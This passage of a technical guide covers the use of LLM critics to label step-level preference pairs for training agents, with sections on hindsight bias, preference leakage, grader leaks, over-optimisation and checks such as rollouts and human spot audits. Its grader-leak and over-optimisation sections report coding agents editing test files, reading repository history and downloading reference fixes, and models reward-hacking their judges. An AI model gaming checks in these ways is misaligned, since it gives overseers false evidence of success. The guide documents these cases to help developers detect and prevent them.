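| Critic without the correct answer | 44.9% | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.6% | 36.6% |
| Critic with the correct answer | 44.2% | 42.8% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 38.4% |

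Giving the critic the correct answer added 1.8 points on average, but most of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the difference was seven of 125 questions. On the other three datasets, the answer added an average of about half a point, and on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, the critic did slightly better without it. The Bamboogle result is also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic with a larger and generally more accurate one, the score fell back to 40.8%, the same as with no critic.

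The experiment had no critic that was blind to the result. Even without the correct answer, the critic could often guess from the later searches and the agent's final answer whether the attempt had succeeded. In a separate check on 20 attempts, removing the correct answer moderately lowered the critic's agreement with human labels. This suggests the answer helps a critic place blame, although people who judge in hindsight can make the same mistake as the critic.

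*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured the effect of a chance failure more directly, using models that write lessons from past runs, a task close to a critic's. In each of 256 invented tasks, a scripted run used the more reliable of two tools and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

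Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading such a lesson, compared with 0.4% after an irrelevant note. The effect was about four times as large when the record did not state that failures were independent of each other, but in those tasks a recent failure could reasonably suggest a current fault, so not every such choice was a clear mistake. Six models showed the effect, while for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was below 10 percentage points. Lessons from a lucky success of the less reliable tool had almost no comparable effect.

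Instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the same instruction was used for both successes and failures and also allowed the model to recommend no change.

### The hidden-result check

A developer can test whether a critic relies on the result by having it label the same steps again with the result hidden and counting the verdicts that change. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar design to test for hindsight bias. It gives a model the true value of a quantity in one condition, withholds that value in the other, and treats a shift towards it as a sign of bias.

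For agent steps, the second prompt should leave out the final score, the correct answer, all later steps and any comment written after the run, but otherwise match the original. As in the order-swap test, the developer should also repeat the original prompt to measure ordinary variation.

Suppose the developer tests 200 steps from failed attempts. Hiding the result from the critic changes 36 verdicts, while repeating the original prompt changes 8. If 30 of the 36 go from fail to pass, knowing about the failure is probably making the critic too harsh. Successful attempts need the same test, because a good result can lead the critic to excuse a forbidden step, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Those verdicts would go from pass to fail once the result is hidden.

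A changed verdict does not always mean the original label was wrong. A person should check a sample of the changed verdicts to see whether the agent could have known about the problem when it acted. If the page already said that the restaurant was closed on 19 June, seeing the result helped the critic notice a real mistake. If that information appeared only on a later page, the step was reasonable and should not become the rejected action.

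The safest arrangement is to hide the result from the critic that labels the pairs. A second critic that is given the result can still flag steps for a closer look. *Self-Distilled RLVR* offers a less strict rule for reinforcement learning, under which privileged information can change the amount of credit but never turn a reward into a penalty. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be to let the second critic lower a pair's weight but not reverse its order.

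*SCOPE-RL* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using a fixed judge that cannot override the answer checker and labels steps only in attempts with a correct final answer. This protects sound steps in failed attempts from blame, but it leaves no step labels for tasks where every attempt fails, which is where critics are most useful.

### When the critic is related to the model that wrote the actions

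A critic's liking for its own style can extend to other models that have learned that style from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this bias in chat models. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
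- They belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. Two students then answered the same test questions, and each of their two teacher models judged which answers were better.

Let a be the win rate that a judge gives its own student, and b the win rate that the other judge gives the same student. The judge's excess is

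(a − m) / m, where m = (a + b) / 2

and the preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, then m is 50% and the score is 20%. Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce the gap by itself.

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
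| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

For two evenly matched students, 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62%, while the other judge gives that student about 38%. In the inheritance tests, an intermediate model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the data for a new student. The judge's preferences remained almost as strong after these two rounds of training.

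Every row in the table compares a GPT judge with a Gemini judge, using one kind of student. In the two same-family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data, but GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students in the first test, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them in the second. Results also depended on the pair of models. When each model both wrote training data and judged the students, scores ranged from 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but were −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama judge answers similarly. Or most of the bias may have come from Gemini, because one biased judge is enough to raise the score.

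Asking a judge whether it recognises its student doesn't reveal the bias, because the judges did about as well as chance at this. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The cues that identify a student are partly stylistic. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

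Later work has examined related questions but has not repeated the experiment. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges' preference for models from their own family, in panels where no judge scores its own outputs. It also cites a 2026 finding of such a preference in rubric-based grading. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent verification.

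A model that both proposes the better action and scores it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Critical Step Optimization, may favour its own wording. Suppose the agent and the stronger model both propose clicking 19 June, with different written reasoning. The actions are equally good, but the stronger model may score its own version higher. The resulting pair teaches the agent to copy that model's wording. If a related model later evaluates the agent, the copied wording can inflate the agent's score again.

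Preference Leakage did not test agents, so the size of this effect in agents is unknown. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing, so it would probably affect an agent's messages to customers most.

As with self-preference, the sign to look for is that the model's proposals win more often under its own scoring than under an unrelated critic's. For example, if the model prefers its own actions in 80% of pairs and a critic from another model family prefers them in 65%, a person should review the pairs on which the two disagree.

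Using an unrelated critic prevents the most direct form of the problem. Another option is to take both actions in each pair from the same model. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged pairs of its own answers, so a preference for its own outputs could not favour either one. Pairs sampled entirely from the policy have the same advantage.

If neither option is possible, the developer can correct the critic's scores using a separate set of human-labelled examples. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly preferred a related student than wrongly preferred its opponent. This kind of correction reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3, while adding an instruction to the judge's prompt did not reduce it (18.3).

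### When grading information reaches the agent

Grading information can reach an agent through a rubric, a critic's comment or a test file. Suppose a user asks for "somewhere quiet" and the hidden rubric accepts only two restaurants. The agent chooses another, and the critic comments that it should have picked one of those two. If the comment stays in the agent's history, the agent will probably pick an accepted restaurant next, and the critic will pass the step. A preference pair built from that state teaches the agent to follow a comment it won't have in real use, rather than to recognise a quiet restaurant.

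Such leaks are common. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of agents in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Sixty of the environments gave the agents some form of the reference material, most often through feedback text, hidden data attached to tool results, and error messages intended to help the agent retry. One coding environment listed all the hidden tests by name after every failed submission. The environments now report only correctness, scores and counts.

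Even a pass-or-fail result reveals information about the correct answer if the agent can keep trying. An agent choosing among four available dates can find the right one by submitting each in turn, so the developer also has to limit the number of graded attempts.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Intern-S2-Preview report in August 2026. For coding tasks, it describes a strict separation between the agent's workspace and the grader:

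| Material | While the agent works | During grading |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix | Absent from the workspace | Available to the grader |
| Hidden tests and their names | Absent from the workspace | Added after the agent stops |
| Tests the agent can see | The agent can edit them | The grader restores the originals |
| Repository history | One starting commit, with no links to the remote copy | No later fix for the agent to have found |
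| Task identifiers | Removed where they would reveal the original bug report | Not needed by the agent |

The agent earns the reward only if its code fixes the reported problem and passes the tests for existing features. The system records missing grading files and crashed tests separately from failures caused by the agent's code. Otherwise, a broken grader could lead a critic or a developer to blame a sound step.

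*Intern-S2-Preview* gives no figure for how much leakage these measures prevented, but *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often coding agents took shortcuts before its defences were in place. Agents read the repository's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. In another 2.5% of cases, the agent did nothing wrong, but the grader applied the reference fix, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work.

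When one shortcut is blocked, agents can turn to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the repository history of one environment, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Those attempts averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A critic trained or prompted to copy the outcome checker's judgements would have learned to approve the download.

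The same precautions apply when a critic does the grading. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, adds the rubric to the agent's container only after the agent's turn has ended. Its grader also ignores instruction files that the agent leaves behind, which could influence the verdict. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) likewise adds the checking program after the agent exits and deletes it once it has run.

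Developers can check for leaks by searching the agent's prompts and recorded runs for hidden test names, sentences from the rubric, reference answers and attempts to open the grader's files. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) includes such a scan of its training prompts and saved runs. Zarov and colleagues also examined the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment and looked for large groups of attempts with identical scores. For preference pairs, the search should cover both actions and the history before them, because the policy trains on all of it.

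### When the labelling critic also measures progress

If the same critic labels the training pairs and tests the trained agent, an error it makes in both roles can look like improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent books 100 restaurant tables in a test before training, and 50 of the bookings are correct. The critic approves those 50 and also 10 with the wrong date, so it reports a success rate of 60%. Training on the critic's labels then makes the agent describe its choices more confidently. When the test is repeated, 50 bookings are still correct, but the critic now approves 30 of the wrong ones and reports 80%.

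In one Preference Leakage experiment close to this situation, models labelled pairs of answers for DPO, without writing the training answers themselves, and then judged the trained students. The preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students had trained on the judges' own answers. Labels alone therefore seem to transfer much less of the judge's preferences than text does. But the 5.2% is uncertain. The score was −2.7% when Li and colleagues put a few of the judge's answers in the student's prompt without any training, so differences of a few points may be noise.

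The warning sign is a widening gap between the critic's scores and an independent measure as training continues. For the booking agent, this measure could be a program that compares the reservation record with the request. When no program can check the result, people can label a fixed set of test runs from each version of the agent. A judge from another model family costs less than human labelling, but it may miss some of the same errors as the critic.

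Information can also leak from the test to the critic. If a developer keeps revising the critic's prompt until its verdicts match the test labels, agreement on that test no longer shows how accurate the critic is on new tasks. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for agents that operate computers, identifies three points where test information can leak in: the judge's training data, the search for a good prompt, and the fitting of its scores.

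Its training data shares no task goals with the tests or with the environments used for reinforcement learning. The developers chose the prompt for judging success using about 20 human-labelled runs, and a second prompt using another model's descriptions of about 1,000 runs. They did not use the test labels to choose either prompt. With so few human-labelled runs, the first prompt could fit their peculiarities, but that error would at least show up on the separate tests.

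The independent sample has to be large enough to show a problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check GPT-5.1's verdicts on 50 queries. If two judges agree on 80% of 50 cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a shared drift of 5 points between two versions of an agent would be too small to detect. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about 4 points.

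## Over-trust in the critic and how to check its labels

Even a critic from an unrelated model family that can't see how a run ended will make mistakes. Over-trust means letting the critic's verdict decide a label that the developer could have checked. In the restaurant booking example, a developer with a test copy of the site can let the agent continue from "click 12 June" and compare the final reservation with the request. Accepting the critic's "pass" avoids the extra run, but if the verdict is wrong, a wrong label enters the training data. Relying on the critic is easier to justify when the user asks for "somewhere quiet", because no program can check the answer.

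### How over-trust grows over training rounds

An audit measures the critic on steps that the agent took before training, but training changes which steps the agent takes. The agent reaches pages that the audit never covered. It also stops making the mistakes that the critic catches but keeps making the ones that the critic misses, which can become more common because the critic's labels reward them.

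Suppose a critic catches 90% of ordinary errors but only 20% of wrong dates on pages that hide the selected date. The table shows how its recall could change over one round of training even though the critic stays the same.

| Per 100 steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong dates on pages that hide the date | 1 | 4 |
| Errors the critic catches | 8.3 | 2.6 |
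| Recall | 83% | 43% |

The critic now finds 69% fewer errors, but the actual number of errors has fallen by only 40%, and false passes have doubled from 1.7 to 3.4 per 100 steps. A developer who still relied on the first audit would estimate the critic's recall at 83%, when it is now about 43%.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias alone. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The exp(Q/β) policy described for Agent Q has the same weakness, because overrating an action raises its probability as much as a real improvement of the same size would.

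Repeated rounds also make it easier for the policy to exploit the critic than training on fixed pairs does, because the critic then labels actions from a policy trained on its earlier labels.

### When the score rises and performance falls

Even a single round of DPO can train a model past the point where it performs best. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained small chat-era models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each with seven values of β and three sizes of model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When the constraint on that movement was weak, most runs of the largest model peaked in the first quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

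A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted these results well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here R is the measured performance, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The formula gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and no improvement at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer can't use the formula to choose a stopping point in advance, because fitting the constants requires results from several checkpoints.

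The usual training statistics were not useful warning signs. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's win rate and the share of pairs that its implicit rewards ranked correctly. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a Portuguese chat model. The reward margin in the training log reached a perfect 1.0, but the model's answers did not change at all.

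Choudhury's experiments provide direct evidence of over-optimisation in agents. Choudhury trained a policy with online DPO, in which a process reward model scores the policy's new actions during training. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Testing on new tasks therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the policy's actions. Choudhury leaves open how to detect over-optimisation without measuring success.

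More recent work found the same pattern when language models act as judges. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes search tasks, a second solves them and a third judges the answers. When the judge stayed frozen, training ended in reward hacking. Retraining the judge on data from the system itself, or on real data, greatly reduced the problem. Retraining keeps the judge up to date with the agent's current behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee the new labels are right.

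Known answers for a small share of the prompts may also be enough to keep training stable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged its own solutions to reasoning problems and was trained on those judgements. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward continued to increase, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. These were reasoning problems, so the share an agent would need is unknown.

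High agreement with people before training is weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable during training. The judge of plans in *LiteGUI* (2026) agreed with human labels in 90% of cases, but only 81% of the plans it rated as good were good. *LiteGUI* states that this test does not rule out reward hacking during training. The training reward weights the judge's score at 0.30 and a comparison with recorded actions at 0.60, which limits how much the agent can gain from the judge's mistakes.

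A judge can also agree with human labels more often on the examples used to tune it than on others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human labels in 80% of cases on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but in only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If each directory counts once and the full set includes the first 15, the judge matched the human labels on 16 of the other 39. The paper also describes a change to an agent that raised its score through wording alone, without making its defect reports more precise.

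### Critical Step Optimization

Critical Step Optimization uses the critic to find promising pairs but leaves the decision about each label to a rollout. Li and colleagues released the method in February 2026 and published it in the Findings of ACL in July. Their policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on successful runs. The method works as follows:

1. The policy attempts the training tasks, and the method keeps only the failed attempts.
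2. At each step of a failed attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions.
3. The same Claude model, now prompted as a critic, scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. For each alternative above 0.65, the policy continues from that action until the task ends.
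5. If the run succeeds, the alternative becomes the chosen action and the original becomes the rejected one.

The policy then trains on the pairs with DPO. The procedure can run again with new failures from the trained policy, and Li and colleagues used up to two rounds.

In the booking example, the critic might score "click 12 June" at 0.3, "turn to July" at 0.6 and "click 19 June" at 0.8. Only "click 19 June" would go to a rollout. If the policy then completed a booking that matched the request, a pair preferring "click 19 June" to "click 12 June" would enter the training data.

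Having the policy finish the task is important because an action that works for a stronger model may be useless to a weaker one. Claude might propose a script that reads all the tables at once and be able to interpret the output. If the 8-billion-parameter policy can't interpret it, the rollout will probably fail and the pair won't enter the data.

The thresholds depend on the critic's prompt. The rubric gives 35% of the weight to correct code, 25% to relevance, 20% to logical progress, 15% to the use of available information and 5% to the quality of the reasoning. It also sets 0.4 to 0.8 as the expected range for most actions. A developer with a different rubric would need to choose new thresholds. Small changes to the thresholds seem to matter little, since thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 gave a score only one point lower.

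The table compares the method with others that started from the same model. The first test is GAIA-Text-103, which contains the text-only questions from GAIA, and the second is XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 difficult search tasks.

| Training | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.9% | 23.0% |
| Step DPO at every step, same critic | 38.9% | 25.0% |
| IPR, with rollout labels | 44.6% | 24.0% |
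| Critical Step Optimization | 49.5% | 29.0% |

GAIA-Text-103 has 103 questions, so each is worth about one point. The full method therefore answered about 14 more questions than the starting model and 11 more than step DPO with the same critic. Thirteen of the 14 came from the two easier levels. Li and colleagues based each result on three runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. That uncertainty is about five points for a single score near 50%, so the five-point advantage over IPR is much less certain than the improvement over the starting model.

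### What the critic and the rollout each contributed

Li and colleagues also tested the method without the critic and without the rollout.

| Method for selecting pairs | GAIA-Text-103 | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and rollout | 49.5% | 671 |
| Rollout only | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Critic only | 43.6% | 4,126 |

The critic mainly reduced the number of training pairs needed, and the rollout check supplied most of the accuracy. Leaving out the critic lowered the score by one question, which could easily be chance, but nearly tripled the number of pairs. Leaving out the rollout check lowered the score by six questions, even though the policy trained on six times as many pairs. That difference is not conclusive either, but it is more believable because step DPO, which also trained on unchecked labels from this critic, scored low too.

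Without the check, the critic's labels still raised the score from 35.9% to 43.6%, while step DPO with the same critic reached only 38.9%. The critic's verdict decided the label in both methods, but the critic-only version kept just the steps where the scores were far apart. That is one likely reason it did better, because a critic's errors reverse a wide gap less often than a narrow one.

Li and colleagues say their method needs labels at only 16% of steps. But that figure appears to be the share of the critic's pairs that passed the rollout, since 671 is 16% of 4,126, and the share of all steps would be smaller. If both versions drew on the same failed attempts, 84% of the critic's pairs did not pass.

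The starting policy answers only about a third of the test questions, so it will often choose a good action and then fail later in the run. The failed rollouts therefore don't show that 84% of the critic's labels are wrong. A failed rollout is a reason to leave a pair out, but not to reverse it.

The score also depended on which model produced the actions. It was 49.5% when Claude's successful actions were paired with the policy's failures, 46.6% when both actions came from Claude, and 42.7% when both came from the policy. The rollout limits preference leakage, because Claude's bias toward its own wording can't make an unsuccessful action the preferred one. The policy can still learn that wording from Claude's successful actions.

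The method also worked when other models proposed the actions instead of Claude. On the 39 easiest questions, the policy's score rose from 46.2% to 53.8% with GPT-4.1, 56.4% with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, and 61.5% with Claude. The GPT-4.1 and Qwen results differ by only one question, so their order means little.

### Costs and limits of the rollout check

Preparing the data for one round took about 168 million tokens, 19% more than the 141 million for step DPO, not counting the tokens used to sample the policy's attempts. The comparison includes the critic's scoring and the verification rollouts, but it doesn't list the tokens Claude used to write five alternatives at each step, so the difference may be larger. Token counts also leave out the time agents spend waiting for websites and tools.

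The rollout check requires a known answer or another reliable test of success, and an environment where the agent can resume from the middle of a failed attempt. As with Monte Carlo labels, these requirements rule out most live booking sites. Even in web research, a search engine can return different results the second time, so the continued run may differ for reasons unrelated to the new action.

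One successful rollout may also be luck. Suppose one in five alternatives that reach the rollout raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 60%, and the others leave it at 10%. After one rollout each, 12% of the alternatives pass because they help and 8% pass by luck, so 40% of the pairs would teach the policy an arbitrary preference. Keeping only the alternatives that also pass a second rollout would reduce this to 10%. Only a fifth of the alternatives would need that second rollout, but the developer would lose 40% of the useful pairs.

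The original failure may have been bad luck too. Critical Step Optimization doesn't run the original action again, so it can't distinguish a bad action from a sound one that happened to precede a failure. Repeating the original action a few times from the same state would help, as IPR does with five rollouts per action. For a large dataset, the developer could start with a random sample of pairs and check the rest only if many of the original actions succeed.

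### Voting

Many tasks have no known answer to compare with the result of a rollout. The cheapest alternative is to ask a judge several times and count the votes. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used this method to reward agents that operate computers and phones. A vision-language model judged each attempt several times, and the attempt counted as a success if most of the votes were for success, or all of them under a stricter rule. The judge was given every screenshot but not the agent's statements, which might falsely claim success.

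Yang and colleagues designed the judge to avoid false passes because, in their experiments, these harmed training more than false fails did. They suggest that a success guides the policy more than a failure does, because it gives the policy a specific example to follow.

However, the stricter rule can make preference pairs worse. In the earlier base-rate example, the critic wrongly fails 10% of good actions, and 49% of its pairs reflect no real difference. If the developer asks for three independent votes and treats any split vote as a fail, the false-fail rate rises to 27% and the share of meaningless pairs to 69%. A better rule for pairs is to keep only the actions on which all three votes agree. Under the same assumptions, fewer than 2% of the pairs would be meaningless, but about half of the correct pairs would be lost.

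Votes are rarely independent in practice, as Mohammadi's repeated samples showed. Bu and colleagues tested the ZeroGUI judge, which uses voting, on 500 tasks and found that it agreed with experts on 76.6% of attempts. The three-stage judge they chose instead agreed on 90%. The two judges differ in more than voting, but the result shows that voting doesn't ensure accuracy.

### Judges that investigate the result

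A judge can also look for evidence that the agent's screenshots don't contain. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge for agents that operate phones. A general-purpose model first works out which facts would show that the task succeeded, and a second agent uses the phone to find them. The model then compares these findings with the record of the original attempt and decides whether the task succeeded. In the booking example, the second agent would open the user's list of reservations and read the date.

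Checking a result is usually easier than achieving it. On AndroidWorld, the agent used for checking completed 66.7% of the checking tasks, in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks, in an average of 14.7 steps.

Across three agents, ProRe's verdicts were right for 93.7% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record. The table shows how ProRe's errors, as a share of all attempts in one set, changed as Dai and colleagues added each part of the method.

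| Judge | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the record only | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Also explores the phone, with simple instructions | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Uses planned checking tasks | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Also compares summarised claims | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Repeats the checks with new tasks | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The set appears to contain 116 attempts, so false passes fell from nine (7.7%) to three (2.6%). Exploring the phone with simple instructions more than doubled the false fails, probably because an agent that looks in the wrong place finds no evidence of success. The developer should therefore have the judge distinguish evidence of failure from a lack of evidence, and leave attempts unlabelled when evidence is lacking.

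The method costs about $0.06 per task. Dai and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should retry a task, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. They left reinforcement learning with it to future work, so it may be vulnerable to the same over-optimisation as other judges. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) name reward hacking as an open challenge even where the screen provides objective evidence of success.

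ProRe judges finished attempts, so it can't on its own label a single step. A developer could use it in Critical Step Optimization to investigate the result of each rollout, in place of the known answer. The investigating agent should have read-only access, because an accidental change to a reservation would make the evidence useless.

### Human spot checks

People can check a sample of labels for any task, including those that leave no record to investigate. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, two people checked 518 intermediate results from 100 tasks against a vision-language judge. Agreement was high (κ = 0.87). The judge's false passes came from actions that looked successful in the record while another window covered the real result, and its false fails came from results that appeared only briefly. A reviewer who sees only the screenshots may miss these errors too,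 so the developer should let reviewers open the application.

A spot check shows roughly how accurate the critic's labels are, but it corrects only the labels that people read. The developer can estimate the error rate from a random part of the sample, and reviewers will find more errors per hour if the rest comes from pairs on which critics disagree. The developer should keep the two parts separate, because including the second in the estimate would make the error rate look too high.

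| Check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout by the policy | A test of success and an environment that can resume | One success may be luck |
| Repeated votes | Extra calls to the judge | The votes share the same errors |
| Judge that investigates | A result that remains visible after the run | It may look in the wrong place |
| Human spot check | Reviewers and access to the full result | It covers only a sample |

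For a task without a known answer, an investigating judge is the best choice if the result leaves a record, such as a reservation, a saved file or a changed setting. Human spot checks suit results that depend on taste or judgement, such as whether a restaurant is quiet. Votes are useful alongside either method but are a poor substitute for it. The consensus filter described for mathematics doesn't help here because it needs rollouts with a known answer.

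### Reviewers who rely on a critic

People who check labels can over-trust a critic too. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied this in code review with CriticGPT, a critic the company had trained from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded a description of each one. Contractors then rated reviews of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

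CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into code than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims.

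Reviewers who started from the critic's draft found about as many bugs as the critic alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's, but still more than reviews by people working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and the critique may also have influenced the reviewer.

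In the other 76% of cases, which matter more for automatic labels, the critic reported a problem that did not substantially change the reviewer's opinion. Some of these problems may have been real but minor. A developer who turned every complaint into a "fail" would still have rejected many answers that a person considered good.

The study used 2024 models and short pieces of code, so its error rates don't apply to current critics that review agents' work. It also didn't train a model on the reviews. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but warned that new, consistent biases in the labels could make it worse.

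For agent steps, a critic is most useful for directing a reviewer's attention. The reviewer should label the step before reading the critique, then look on the page for evidence of the problem it describes and record any change to the label. If reviewers often change a correct label after reading a false complaint, the developer should hide the critic's explanations and show only the location of the suspected error.

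### When to stop and when to measure again

The stopping rule needs a measure of success that does not come from the critic. Before training, the developer should set aside about 200 tasks whose results a program, an investigating judge or human reviewers can check. The developer should then save a checkpoint at least every quarter of a pass through the data and test each one on the same tasks.

Training should stop when the critic's score is still rising but the checked success rate has fallen from its best value by more than about twice the standard error of the difference. The developer then returns to the checkpoint with the highest checked success rate. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 80%, that margin is about 8 points, so the fall from 82% to 70% in Choudhury's experiment would trigger the rule. With 50 tasks, the margin is about 16 points, and the same fall would not trigger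 it.

If checked success merely stays flat over two checkpoints while the critic's score rises, the developer should pause and audit the critic before continuing. A new audit is also due in each of these cases:

- A new training round begins. The sample should contain 100 to 200 steps from the latest policy.
- The developer changes the critic, its prompt or the mix of tasks.
- A smaller share of the alternatives that the critic approves succeed in rollouts than in the previous round.
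- The critic returns fewer verdicts than expected. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer, and that these questions silently dropped out of the results.

If the new audit shows that the critic is now more often wrong on one type of step, the developer should remove its labels for that type or have people replace them, then retrain from the last checkpoint that passed the check. If nobody can check any of the results independently, the developer should stop training after one round on fixed pairs.
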